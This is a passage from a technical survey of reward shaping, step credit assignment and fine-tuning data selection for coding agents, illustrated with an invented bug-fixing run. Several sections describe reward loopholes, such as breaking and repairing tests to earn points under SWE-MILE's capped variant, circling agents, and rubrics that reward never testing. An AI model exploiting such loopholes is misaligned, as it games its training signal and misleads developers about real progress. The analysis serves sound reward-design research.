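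Orchard's rubric may also fail to penalize loops. The GPT-4.1 run that continued for 57 steps after its fix had passed the tests could still get a high score, because repeatedly listing directories does not make the run's tests any worse. SWE-PRM's list covers this failure directly.

Han and colleagues also favor short runs when preparing examples for fine-tuning. They delete repeated tests with no meaningful edit in between and exploratory edits that the agent later overwrites. In the invented run, this would probably remove steps 4, 6 and 7. Models fine-tuned on the shortened runs solved more tasks than models fine-tuned on the originals (37.8% against 33.6%, and 59.2% against 56.4%) and took about 10% fewer steps. Han and colleagues also used hidden information about the fix to choose good actions while generating the runs, so the deletions may not explain the gain. The deletions also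 remove examples of recovering from a wrong patch, so an agent would need to learn that skill from other data.

The main argument against penalizing every step is that the agent may take fewer steps by investigating less. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes this happening when an agent was trained to judge code, a related task. A length penalty applied throughout training cut the median number of turns from 10 to 7, but the agent's success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

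The researchers penalized length only in limited circumstances. A run loses 0.6 points if its reward is at least 0.9, it is longer than three quarters of the top-scoring runs in its group, and at least a quarter of the group achieved the top score. Failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems therefore lose nothing. The penalty shortened responses and reduced timeouts, and average reward avoided the late decline seen without it. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gentler penalty for a coding model, in which each additional unit of length adds less to the penalty than the one before. This encourages quick answers to easy requests while leaving room for longer work on hard ones.

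Penalizing only successful runs doesn't reduce the number of tokens used by failed ones, but a grader can do that by stopping them early. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) predict a run's final result from its beginning, using a rubric suited to the task and the run's current stage. Training with these predictions used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on full runs, even counting the judge's tokens, and the trained agent scored 1.9 points higher.

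Some runs also hit the turn limit for reasons that no rubric will fix. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that about 96% of a small model's runs reached the limit, often because the model never produced the required submission command. When they gave it simpler tools and let it finish by answering without a tool call, its success rate rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. Penalizing the long runs would have mistaken a problem with the interface for poor judgment by the agent.

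The best approach is a rubric that grades how the agent responds to failures, with separate controls on time and steps. A program can detect exact repeats, a length penalty can apply only among successful runs on the same task, and a hard limit can stop runs that still go on too long. The judge then doesn't have to weigh a useful test against the time it took, and a developer can change the penalty per step without rewriting the rubric.

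### One rubric item, written two ways

Here is a rubric item that punishes failure:

> Start at 1. Subtract 0.25 for each step in which a test or script fails. The minimum score is 0.

Some training rewards come close to this rule. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) penalize a turn if its output reports certain tool, command or execution errors. The penalty is 0.5, but a cap reduces it to 0.25. They don't specify whether a failing test counts. If it does, steps 3, 5 and 7 of the invented run each lose 0.25, while the wrong patch in step 4 loses nothing. With two small models, their full training method achieved higher success rates during training than the baselines, but it also changed several other things, so this is weak evidence for the error penalty itself.

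The next version grades the response:

> Start with a score of 1. For each step in which a test or script fails, read on until the agent writes a new patch or submits. Subtract 0.25 if the agent ignores the failure or misreads the output. Also subtract 0.25 if the failed step repeats an earlier command on identical code with no reason to expect a different result. Do not subtract for the failure itself, because some failures are expected, such as when a script that reproduces the bug fails before the fix. Give 0 if the agent never runs a check, or if it submits without either resolving a failure or showing that the failure is unrelated to the task. The minimum score is 0. Cite the step numbers.

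The two versions rank the same runs very differently:

| Run | Punishes the failure | Grades the response |
|---|---|---|
| Invented run as recorded | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The same run without the rerun in step 7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Agent submits the wrong patch right after step 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent fixes serializer.py directly and never tests it | 1.00 | 0 |

Under the item that punishes failure, an agent that never tests its work scores highest, and an agent that submits a patch it knows is wrong scores higher than one that keeps working until the bug is fixed. The other item reverses both rankings.

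The sentence about repeated commands is necessary because the agent's next action after step 7 was to read serializer.py. A judge that looked only at what followed the failure would credit the agent with responding well to a pointless rerun. The words "identical code" are also necessary. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, has a label for retrying a failed action "without an intervening change", but that wording, read literally, would exclude step 7. The judge should therefore receive the fingerprints of the project files with the log.

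Subtracting points also works better than averaging a score over all the failures, because with an average, an agent could offset one ignored failure by producing several easy ones and handling them well.

The judge should score this item without seeing the official patch, because knowing the fix could make a reasonable investigation look slow. Even then, the item won't catch an agent that keeps writing new wrong patches if each is a plausible response to the last failure, so runs also need a limit on steps or spending.

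## Rewarding steps in training by what they change

The rubrics in Orchard and SWE-TRACE give one score to a whole run, so in training every step of the run still receives the same credit. Training can instead score the state of the work after each step and reward the step for the change in score. A step that breaks something then lowers the score immediately, and a later step that repairs it raises the score again.

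### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can easily teach an agent the wrong thing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A coding agent that earned a point for each test it repaired and lost none for breaking one could similarly collect points by breaking and repairing the same test over and over.

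The paper behind those slides has a remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add this bonus for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If it is 1, the bonus is the change in potential, and an agent that leaves a state and returns to it gets no net bonus. In Klassen's example, the agent loses 1 point for each move. If it also gets 3 points for every move towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn a total of 1 point, so it can gain points forever by going back and forth. If the step back also loses 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points in total, the same as with no bonus.

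The proof uses $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. Shaping changes this to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in $s$ loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that other kinds of added reward can change which behaviour is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

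The choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen suggests using a potential that approximates the best value the agent could achieve from each state. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. For a coding agent, the potential can depend on the number of repaired tests.

For runs that end, the potential must also be zero at the final state. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the bonuses in a run of $N$ steps add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting potential is the same for every run of a task, but the final one depends on what the agent did. In his example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Unless $\gamma$ is very low, the agent learns to prefer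 the ending with no reward. Setting the final potential to zero prevents this because the last step then takes back the bonuses the run collected.

### How SWE-MILE scores a step

SWE-MILE, the training method from Cui and colleagues, applies this idea to bug fixing with two potentials.

The *navigation potential* $\Phi^{\text{navi}}$ measures how much the agent has seen of the relevant files, which come from the human fix or from annotations in the training data. A file scores 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents, and $\Phi^{\text{navi}}$ is the average score over the relevant files. A file's score never falls, so rereading it adds nothing. A failed attempt to open a file also adds nothing.

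The *verification potential* uses the hidden tests:

$$\Phi^{\text{veri}} = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b$$

Here $p$ is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and $b$ is the share of pass-to-pass tests that the agent has broken. The fixed deduction of 0.1 ensures that a single broken test still matters in a project with thousands of them. The overall potential and the reward for step $t$ are

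$$\Phi_t = 0.05\,\Phi_t^{\text{navi}} + 0.2\,\Phi_t^{\text{veri}}, \qquad r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

After each edit, the training system replays the edit in a second copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there while the agent keeps working. The agent never sees the results. In one training run of 9,600 attempts, Cui and colleagues measured about four of these checks per attempt. Each check took about 9 seconds, but they ran in parallel and added only about 2 seconds to an attempt. This works because replaying the same edits on the same code nearly always produces the same files, whereas replaying actions on a live website would not give such consistent results.

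Most steps change neither potential, so a third formula passes part of each later reward back to the steps before it:

$$C_t = r_t + 0.2\sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

A malformed tool call also loses 0.25. The method then adds $C_t$ to the outcome advantage, which is the same for every step in an attempt.

### The invented run under SWE-MILE

Suppose serializer.py is the only relevant file.

| Step | Action | What changes | Immediate reward | With backward credit |
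|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code | serializer.py appears in the results | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| 2 | Read parser.py | Nothing | 0 | +0.023 |
| 3 | Write and run the reproduction script | Nothing | 0 | +0.025 |
| 4 | Patch parser.py | 5 of 100 tests break | −0.025 | +0.008 |
| 5 | Run the tests and the script | Nothing | 0 | +0.037 |
| 6 | Revert the patch | The 5 tests pass again | +0.025 | +0.061 |
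| 7 | Rerun the script, unchanged | Nothing | 0 | +0.040 |
| 8 | Read serializer.py | The agent sees the file's contents | +0.040 | +0.076 |
| 9 | Patch serializer.py | Both fail-to-pass tests pass | +0.200 | +0.200 |
| 10 | Run the tests and the script | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | Submit | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The wrong patch loses 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.025. Reading serializer.py raises its count from 0.2 to 1, which earns 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

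The test run that located the bug and the pointless rerun both get an immediate reward of zero. The test run's traceback in step 5 led the agent to serializer.py, but the run changed no files, and the search had already listed that path. Backward credit ranks the two steps in the wrong order, giving 0.040 to the rerun and 0.037 to the test run. The rerun comes two steps before the fix and the test run four, and each step removes a tenth of the credit. SWE-MILE measures the state of the code and which files the agent has seen, but not what the agent has learned, so it can only credit a test for being close to later gains. For the same reason, even the wrong patch gets a small positive credit.

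Training reinforces actions that earn more than the alternatives at the same point, so comparing two steps of one run overstates the problem. If the agent had read serializer.py in step 7 instead of rerunning the script, that step would have earned 0.076 instead of 0.040. Over many attempts, the credit therefore favours the direct route. It can also favour useful tests, if they tend to lead to a fix soon afterwards. The effect fades quickly, though. A step receives 12% of the reward for a fix five steps later, but only 2% for a fix 20 steps later.

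The credits are also small next to the outcome advantage. In the earlier example, where two of four attempts pass, every step of the invented run has an outcome advantage of 0.667. Adding the credits brings the retry to 0.706 and the revealing test to 0.703, so training encourages both almost equally.

Step credit matters more when nearly all attempts end the same way. Cui and colleagues use 16 attempts per task, so if only one passes, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.067. An edit in a failed attempt that repairs one of two fail-to-pass tests receives +0.1, which is enough for training to encourage the edit even though the attempt failed.

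Wasted steps after the fix reduce the reward more. If an attempt hits the turn or context limit with working code, its outcome reward is the step at which the code first passed divided by the total number of steps. With a 10-step limit, the invented run would earn 0.9, compared with 0.5 under the halving rule from Song and colleagues. An agent that fixed the bug in step 6 and then took unnecessary steps until it hit a 100-step limit would earn 0.06.

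### Does the guarantee survive?

The backward term does not keep the 1999 guarantee, and the method had already lost it before adding that term.

One reason is that Cui and colleagues describe no reset of the potential to zero at the end of a run, so the run keeps whatever reward it has collected. A patch that repairs every fail-to-pass test but breaks one of 100 others fails the task, yet it ends with a potential of 0.229, compared with 0.25 for a correct fix. The outcome reward of 1 still puts every passing run ahead of every failing one, but an agent that maximised the total reward could accept a slightly lower chance of passing in exchange for better partial fixes.

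The other reason is that SWE-MILE counts a step's own change in full but later changes at 18% or less, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent values each action by the full sum of the rewards that follow. With $\gamma = 1$ and the potential reset to zero at the end, the shaping rewards after any point add up to minus the current potential, whatever the agent does next. Shaping that met these conditions exactly would therefore favour no action over another on average, and in this kind of training it could only reduce noise. SWE-MILE's shaping rewards don't cancel in this way, so the method can favour some steps over others, but the agent can also learn bad habits from a badly chosen potential.

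A step that breaks a test still has a net penalty after the agent repairs the test, because the repair offsets at most 18% of the original penalty. Across the whole run, however, the penalties and rewards no longer sum to zero. A later reward adds credit to more earlier steps than an earlier penalty takes credit from, so the wrong patch and its revert add a total of 0.006 to the credits in the invented run, which is too little to worry about.

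The version of SWE-MILE for writing whole projects from a specification has a larger gap. Its potential is the number of passing tests. A single step can gain at most 3 tests and lose at most 6, and the method multiplies the result by 0.1. These caps limit sudden jumps, but they also mean that gains and losses no longer always cancel. An agent that broke 20 tests in one step would lose 0.6, and it could then earn 2.0 by repairing them no more than three at a time. Cui and colleagues argue that potential differences prevent this kind of exploit, which is true only without the caps. They report no agent that learned it, but anyone who copies the design should check for it.

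### What the training achieved

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,952 Python tasks with each of several methods. The table shows the average success rate over four attempts per task. GiGPO and GraphGPO, explained below, compare steps across attempts.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Turns | SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
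| GRPO, outcome reward | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 93.5 | 34.7% | 91.2 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 91.4 | 35.1% | 89.7 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 117.3 | 36.6% | 120.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

Training on the outcome alone made the agent more successful and reduced the total text it wrote, but its runs took 43% more turns on SWE-bench Verified and 30% more on SWE-bench Pro. SWE-MILE improved success more while taking about as many turns as the base model, 28% fewer than GRPO on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is not neutral, since Cui and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods and used a different judge model for SWE-TRACE.

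The ablations are a fairer test.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Turns | SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |
| Without navigation | 62.0% | 87.3 | 38.0% | 87.8 |
| Without backward credit | 61.4% | 94.4 | 38.3% | 89.2 |
| Without verification | 60.7% | 96.4 | 35.8% | 95.7 |
| Without either potential | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |

The potentials together account for more than four points on both benchmarks and for nearly all of the savings in turns. The verification potential matters more than the navigation potential. Backward credit also helps, although it moves the method further from the theorem. The gaps of one or two points are weak evidence, because each figure is the best of several checkpoints and comes without a margin of error.

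Success rises and then falls as either weight increases, and too much weight on the verification potential reduces success the most. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong step rewards suppress exploration. In the invented run, for example, the wrong patch would lose 0.125 if the verification weight were 1 instead of 0.2, and an agent could learn to avoid any edit that might break something, even one that would show where the bug is.

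Shorter runs do not prove that the agent learned to tell useful failures from useless ones, because it may have dropped some useful tests along with the blind retries. Counts of exact repeats and failing tests before and after training would help settle this, but Cui and colleagues report neither.

### Comparing steps taken from the same state

Another family of methods finds states that several attempts at a task reached, and compares what happened after each choice made there. These methods don't need a potential.

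*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which groups all the actions that the agent took from the same state, across all attempts. Each action gets a discounted return, which is the final reward reduced for every step still to go. The action's step credit is its return minus the group's average, divided in some versions by the group's standard deviation. GiGPO adds this credit to the usual outcome advantage.

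In their main example, an agent in an online shop clicks the wrong item, goes back to the results page, clicks the right item and succeeds. In another attempt, it clicks "Next Page" from the same results and fails. With a discount of 0.9, if clicking the right item has a return of 1, clicking the wrong item has 0.81 because it came two steps earlier, and clicking "Next Page" has 0. The average is 0.60, so clicking the wrong item gets a credit of +0.21. This is less than the direct choice gets, but training still encourages the detour because the other attempt failed.

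GraphGPO, from Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, merges all the attempts into one map of states and actions. It finds the shortest known route from each state to success, even if the route combines parts of different attempts. An action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

$$R = \omega^{\,d(s') + 1}$$

where $d(s')$ is the number of steps from $s'$ to success and $\omega$ is a discount. The method compares this with the other actions from $s$ and divides by their standard deviation. A good step in a failed attempt can therefore earn credit if it leads to a state from which another attempt succeeded. A detour that returns to an earlier state appears as a loop and scores low.

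Using either method on code requires a rule for when two states are the same. Cui and colleagues treated states as the same if they matched in the number of hidden tests of each kind that passed and in the relevant files the agent had found and opened. The next table applies this definition to the invented run, with no other attempts in the comparison and a discount of 0.9. The two columns use different scales.

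| Step | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Script reproduces the bug | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| 4. Wrong patch to parser.py | −0.06 | −1.53 |
| 5. Tests fail, traceback leads to serializer.py | −0.03 | −1.00 |
| 6. Revert | +0.03 | +1.00 |
| 7. Unchanged rerun | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| 8. Read serializer.py | +0.19 | +1.63 |
| 9. Correct patch | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Final test run | −0.05 | −1.00 |

Both methods rate the blind retry above the test that located the bug. GiGPO gives the retry a bonus because it happened late in a successful run. More attempts would change these scores. For example, if another agent had submitted the same wrong patch without testing it, the score for the test run in step 5 would rise to about zero under GraphGPO, because testing would no longer be the worst choice from that state.

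The underlying problem would remain, however, because this definition of a state includes the hidden test results. If the state already records that the patch is wrong, a test that reveals this to the agent doesn't change the state. Reverting the patch also returns the run to its earlier state, even though the agent has since seen the traceback.

This matters less in the settings the methods were designed for. Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on WebShop, an online shop, and ALFWorld, a simulated household, where more than 65% of states came up more than once. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld to 90.8%, from 77.6% under GRPO. With a model of that size, GraphGPO beat GiGPO by only one or two points on these benchmarks, but by ten points on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. A Sokoban player can see the whole board, so a failed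 move reveals little, and distance to the goal is a good measure of progress.

Cheng and colleagues also report that 65.3% of steps in successful ALFWorld attempts early in training did not advance the task. Looking into an empty cupboard would count as such a step under a measure based on progress towards the goal, even if the agent learned from it not to look there again.

The shortest route can also overstate how promising a state is. If one lucky attempt out of ten succeeded two steps after a bad patch, GraphGPO treats the patch as two steps from success. *Back to the Definition* (2026) replaces the distance with an estimate of the state's expected return, and outperforms GraphGPO on several agent benchmarks. Its estimates approach the true advantages as the map becomes more complete, but only for states as the designer has defined them.

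Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to find in complex environments. If no states repeat, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. It came close to this on bug fixing, where it scored 58.4% against GRPO's 58.2%.

### Trees of attempts

In a rollout tree, several attempts share a beginning and then branch, and the value of each branching point is the share of attempts below it that succeed. Such a tree can avoid merging states that only look alike, but not every method that uses one keeps them apart. Cui and colleagues class RTMC, which uses such trees, with GiGPO and GraphGPO among methods that group steps reaching equivalent states in different attempts. They did not include RTMC in their comparison.

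If each point in the tree stands for the full history, a detour that returns the code to an earlier state still ends at a new point. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of attempts continued from the end of step 3 and in 90% of those continued from the end of step 6, because by then it has the traceback. The code is the same at both points, but steps 4 to 6 get credit for a gain of 30 percentage points. The same kind of comparison could also show that the rerun in step 7 added nothing.

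The drawback is the extra work of creating branches deliberately, as Shen and colleagues did with their restarts. This is necessary because independent attempts at a bug soon diverge, so few share a history for long. The trainer must also restore the project and its environment each time, not only the conversation text. Zhang proves that without such restoration or strong extra assumptions, a text log may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt.

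### Rescoring a run once the answer is known

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses hindsight to assign credit to each action. After an attempt succeeds, the method shows the model the successful outcome and calculates how likely the model would now be to take each action. It divides this likelihood by the average for the attempt and multiplies the result by the discounted final reward, so actions with above-average likelihood earn extra credit.

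The method protects detours in successful attempts by setting any negative hindsight score for a step to zero. The wrong patch in the invented run would therefore earn the ordinary credit for success, with no extra penalty. Reading serializer.py and patching it would probably earn a bonus.

The scores of the two failed commands are harder to predict. Step 5 could score well because running the tests is natural after any patch, but an agent that knew the answer would have little reason to test a patch to parser.py. The rerun could also score well merely because it repeats an earlier command, since language models predict repeated text easily. The method adds little for failed attempts, because a final reward of zero gives all their steps the same hindsight value.

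With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, close to GiGPO's 90.8% and 75.2%. A version of HCAPO that spreads credit over neighbouring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld. Tan and colleagues also tested HCAPO on questions that require a search engine, but not on code.

### Paying for what a test reveals

SWE-MILE is the easiest of these methods to adapt because its potential can include anything the training system can observe. Two small changes would put steps 5 and 7 in the right order, though neither has been tested in training.

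One option is to subtract 0.01 for an exact repeat, detected with the file fingerprints described earlier. This lowers the blind retry's reward from 0.040 to 0.030, below the revealing test's 0.037. Because the penalty is never positive, an agent cannot collect points from it, even though it is not a difference of potentials. Flaky tests and network calls would need an exemption.

The other change is to reward evidence directly. The navigation potential could count a relevant file as 0.5 once a failing test's output points to it, which is between the 0.2 for a search result and the 1 for the file's contents. Step 5 would then earn 0.015 immediately and 0.049 with backward credit, compared with 0.037 for the retry. Running the same test again would earn no further immediate reward, because the count rises only once. This would still be hindsight grading, since it depends on knowing which file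 is the right one. A test that ruled out parser.py without pointing to serializer.py would earn no immediate reward, even if it was the best test the agent could have run.

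## Choosing which parts of failed runs to train on

Before reinforcement learning, many developers train by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. They collect runs from a strong *teacher* model and train a *student* model to predict what the teacher wrote at each step. They can include or leave out individual steps, but most include or leave out whole runs.

### Keeping whole successes and dropping whole failures

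The usual method is *rejection sampling*, which means training only on the runs that passed. It is popular because no one has to judge individual steps.

However, passing runs contain bad habits. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a study of how to build better training runs, examined runs by two teacher models on real Python bugs. Depending on the teacher, 7.6% or 9.3% of the passing runs used up all 100 turns without finishing normally, and 6.8% or 8.6% of file views showed text the agent had already seen. The teachers never fixed 70.2% or 64.7% of the bugs, which left no passing runs to train on for those bugs, so the student gets the fewest examples of the hardest ones.

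Models can also learn from failed runs. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-Coder, on runs from SWE-smith. That collection has about 25,000 runs, of which 61% failed. They tested each version of the student seven times on SWE-bench Verified. "Masked" means that training ignored the steps a critic model labeled harmful.

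| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 27.7% |
| 5,000 passed and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passed and 5,000 failed, both masked | 29.4% |
| 5,000 failed, masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 passed | 30.9% |
| 5,000 passed and 5,000 failed, only the failed ones masked | 32.2% |

In JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, training on failed runs alone produced most of the improvement over the base model. In a blog post, the team explains that the student learns how a stronger model reasons and uses tools even when the run fails. But adding whole failed runs to the successful ones lowered the result from 30.9% to 28.5%, which supports the usual practice of discarding failed runs.

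### Masking the steps that a critic finds harmful

The JetBrains team read 20 failed runs and judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes. The rest were useful exploration or harmless actions. Their method, step rejection fine-tuning, keeps the failed runs but masks the mistakes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_t w_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ measures how poorly the student predicts the teacher's words at step $t$ of run $i$, given everything before that step. The weight $w_{i,t}$ is 0 for a harmful step in a failed run and 1 for every other step. The student still reads the masked steps as context, so it can learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

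The critic, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 5,000 failed runs for $660, or about 13 cents each. It marked about 7% of their steps as harmful. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, people agreed with 60% of its harmful labels, but it marked only 28% of the steps they considered harmful. Many mistakes therefore probably stayed in the training data.

The best version beat rejection sampling by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Random variation in training could explain part of this, since two models trained with different seeds can differ by 1.1 points. The repeated training on failed runs alone is a better test of masking. Three students trained without masking solved 27.7% to 29.1% of the tasks, and two trained with it solved 29.5% and 29.8%. Masking plausibly gives a small benefit, but if it had no effect, both masked students would still score highest one time in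 ten.

The critic's instructions are strict about detours. The critic first works out the shortest correct path and then compares each step with it. It labels wrong edits and visits to irrelevant files as harmful, even when they were reasonable at the time. It labels repeated actions only as unnecessary, so the student learns to copy them.

Masking by error message takes less work but is worse suited to debugging. SWE-Lego, an earlier training recipe, masks any turn that leads to a tool error. *Agentic-R1* (2025) describes a similar rule for code that crashes, and also masks incorrect reasoning that comes before a correction. If a failing test counts as an error, SWE-Lego's rule masks the reproduction script and the revealing test in the invented run but keeps the wrong patch, because making the edit caused no error. In eight comparisons in *From Patches to Trajectories*, this rule improved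 on rejection sampling by 0 to 1.0 points.

### Training on the stretches where success looks likelier

Orchard's *credit-assignment fine-tuning* selects the steps to keep instead of the steps to mask. Peng and colleagues collected 107,185 runs, of which 32,536 failed. For each failed run, they gave the teacher that produced it the full record and the test results, and asked it to estimate the chance of success along the way:

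$$V(s_t) = P(\text{resolve} \mid h_t,\ \text{outcome}), \qquad c_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$s_t$ is the state before action $t$, $h_t$ is the history up to that point, and $c_t$ is the credit for the action. The teacher rates only a few key steps, and a program fills in the values between them. A *rise segment* is an unbroken stretch of steps in which every $c_t$ is at least 0.05. For failed runs, training covers only the agent's words in these segments, with the earlier history as context. For successful runs, it covers every step, including detours.

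The median segment is about two steps long before merging with the surrounding context. According to Peng and colleagues, the segments capture navigation, finding the right file and partial diagnosis.

Taken literally, $V$ would always be zero, because a run known to have failed has no chance of success. In practice, the teacher uses its knowledge of what went wrong to rate how promising the run looked. Its prompt tells it to start between 0.3 and 0.5, lower the estimate at the critical mistake and end below 0.2. Peng and colleagues report that 98.9% of the curves have an inverted-U shape, rising during exploration and falling towards the failed submission. They take this as a sign that the estimates track real progress, but it mostly shows that the teacher followed the prompt.

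In the ablation, a student trained on 32,000 successful runs solved 59.3% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding rise segments from about as many failed runs raised this to 61.2%. The 1.9-point gain shows that the added material was useful, but not that the method chose the best parts of the failed runs. Showing that would require comparing the segments with whole failed runs or with randomly chosen stretches of them. The best JetBrains result leaves the same question open, because that student also trained on more runs than the one it beat. Neither team tested whether adding the same number of successful runs would have worked better.

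### A failed version of the invented run

Suppose the first eight steps of the invented run stay the same, but the patch in step 9 fixes only one of the two behaviours the hidden tests check. The agent's own script checks only that behaviour, so everything passes in step 10 and the agent submits a patch that fails the hidden tests. The table shows how a teacher might rate this run under Orchard's prompt, starting from 0.35, and what each method would probably do with it.

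| Step | Estimate afterwards | Change | Orchard | Step rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the code | 0.40 | +0.05 | Keep | Keep |
| 2. Read parser.py | 0.40 | 0 | Cut | Mask, if the critic calls the file irrelevant |
| 3. Script reproduces the bug | 0.50 | +0.10 | Keep | Keep |
| 4. Wrong patch to parser.py | 0.35 | −0.15 | Cut | Mask |
| 5. Tests fail, traceback leads to serializer.py | 0.50 | +0.15 | Keep | Probably keep |
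| 6. Revert | 0.55 | +0.05 | Keep | Probably keep |
| 7. Unchanged rerun | 0.55 | 0 | Cut | Keep, as unnecessary but harmless |
| 8. Read serializer.py | 0.65 | +0.10 | Keep | Keep |
| 9. Incomplete patch | 0.25 | −0.40 | Cut | Mask, if the critic notices the gap |
| 10. Tests and script pass | 0.20 | −0.05 | Cut | Keep |
| 11. Submit | 0.10 | −0.10 | Cut | Unclear |

Both methods leave out the wrong patch and train on the test that exposed the cause, but only Orchard also leaves out the blind retry. Omitting the patch is good here because the agent could have opened serializer.py first. It would be less good if the patch had been the best available guess, because the student would get no example of trying such a guess.

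Orchard's result depends on the teacher recording the dip at step 4 and the recovery at step 5. The prompt describes a curve that rises and then falls, which hardly allows for a detour in the middle. Suppose the teacher rates only the start (0.35) and step 8 (0.65), and the program draws a straight line between them. Each step then gains 0.0375, which is below the threshold, so training keeps none of the eight. If the teacher rates step 8 at 0.75 instead, each step gains exactly 0.05, which meets the threshold, so training keeps all eight, including the wrong patch and the blind retry.

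The published definition requires a rise at every step of a segment except the last. Read literally, it also includes the step after each rise, which would bring back the wrong patch, the blind retry and the incomplete final patch. The actual code may exclude that step, and anyone copying the method should make sure theirs does.

### How knowing the outcome colours the labels

A teacher model that is told a run failed may grade a good choice as bad because of the result. The JetBrains critic's input left out whether the run had passed but included every later step, so hiding the outcome solves only part of the problem.

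*SCOPE* (2026) is a training method that asks a model to point out mistakes in finished runs. The prompt reveals the outcome, but to try to limit hindsight, it instructs the model to use only the information available at each step, not to label reasonable exploration as an error, and not to treat a difference from a successful run as proof of a mistake. Showing the model only the record up to each step would be a stronger safeguard, but it would require many more model calls.

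Hindsight does limited damage in imitation learning. In both Orchard and step rejection, the teacher wrote every step before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight affects only which steps the student copies. The danger is greater when knowledge of the answer shapes the steps themselves.

### Building new runs from the reference patch

*From Patches to Trajectories* takes that risk. Its method, P2T, uses the official fix to build better runs, including for bugs that the teacher could not solve alone.

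First, language models turn the fix into a graph of the facts an agent must discover and the work it must complete before it can justify the fix. For the invented bug, one fact might be that serializer.py drops the time zone. Links in the graph show which items depend on others. The score for step $t$ is

$$\text{Prog}_t = \frac{|N_t|}{\max(|A_{t-1}|,\,1)}\cdot\mathbb{1}[N_t \subseteq A_{t-1}]$$

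where $N_t$ is the set of items the step newly establishes and $A_{t-1}$ is the set whose prerequisites were already in place. A step that establishes an item too early scores zero.

A teacher that has not seen the fix then proposes several ten-step continuations. The system can rewrite one step in each to steer it towards an available item, but it rejects any rewrite that names a file or function the agent has not yet seen, or makes a claim the evidence does not support. It picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps the first half and repeats the process. The student never sees the official fix, and the finished run must pass the tests.

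This score can separate the two failures that SWE-MILE ranks in the wrong order. If the traceback in step 5 establishes that serializer.py drops the time zone, the test run scores above zero. The rerun scores zero because it establishes nothing. But the preference for short continuations would probably favour a run that goes straight to serializer.py, so the student might never train on the detour.

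With the teacher that gave better results, a 32-billion-parameter student trained with P2T solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified and cost about 15% less to run than one trained with rejection sampling, which solved 39.6%. When both methods used the same number of training runs, P2T led by only 2.8 points. The researchers attribute the rest of the lead to extra runs on bugs that the teacher would otherwise have failed to fix. Using the same computing power for more ordinary teacher runs did not close the gap.

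Without the check on rewritten steps, the student's success rate fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to make the same unjustified leaps. Choosing at random among equally effective continuations, instead of taking the shortest, lowered the rate only to 48.8%. The difference is eight tasks, each attempted once, so it is weak evidence that the student learns better from shorter runs.

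### Whether the student still learns to recover

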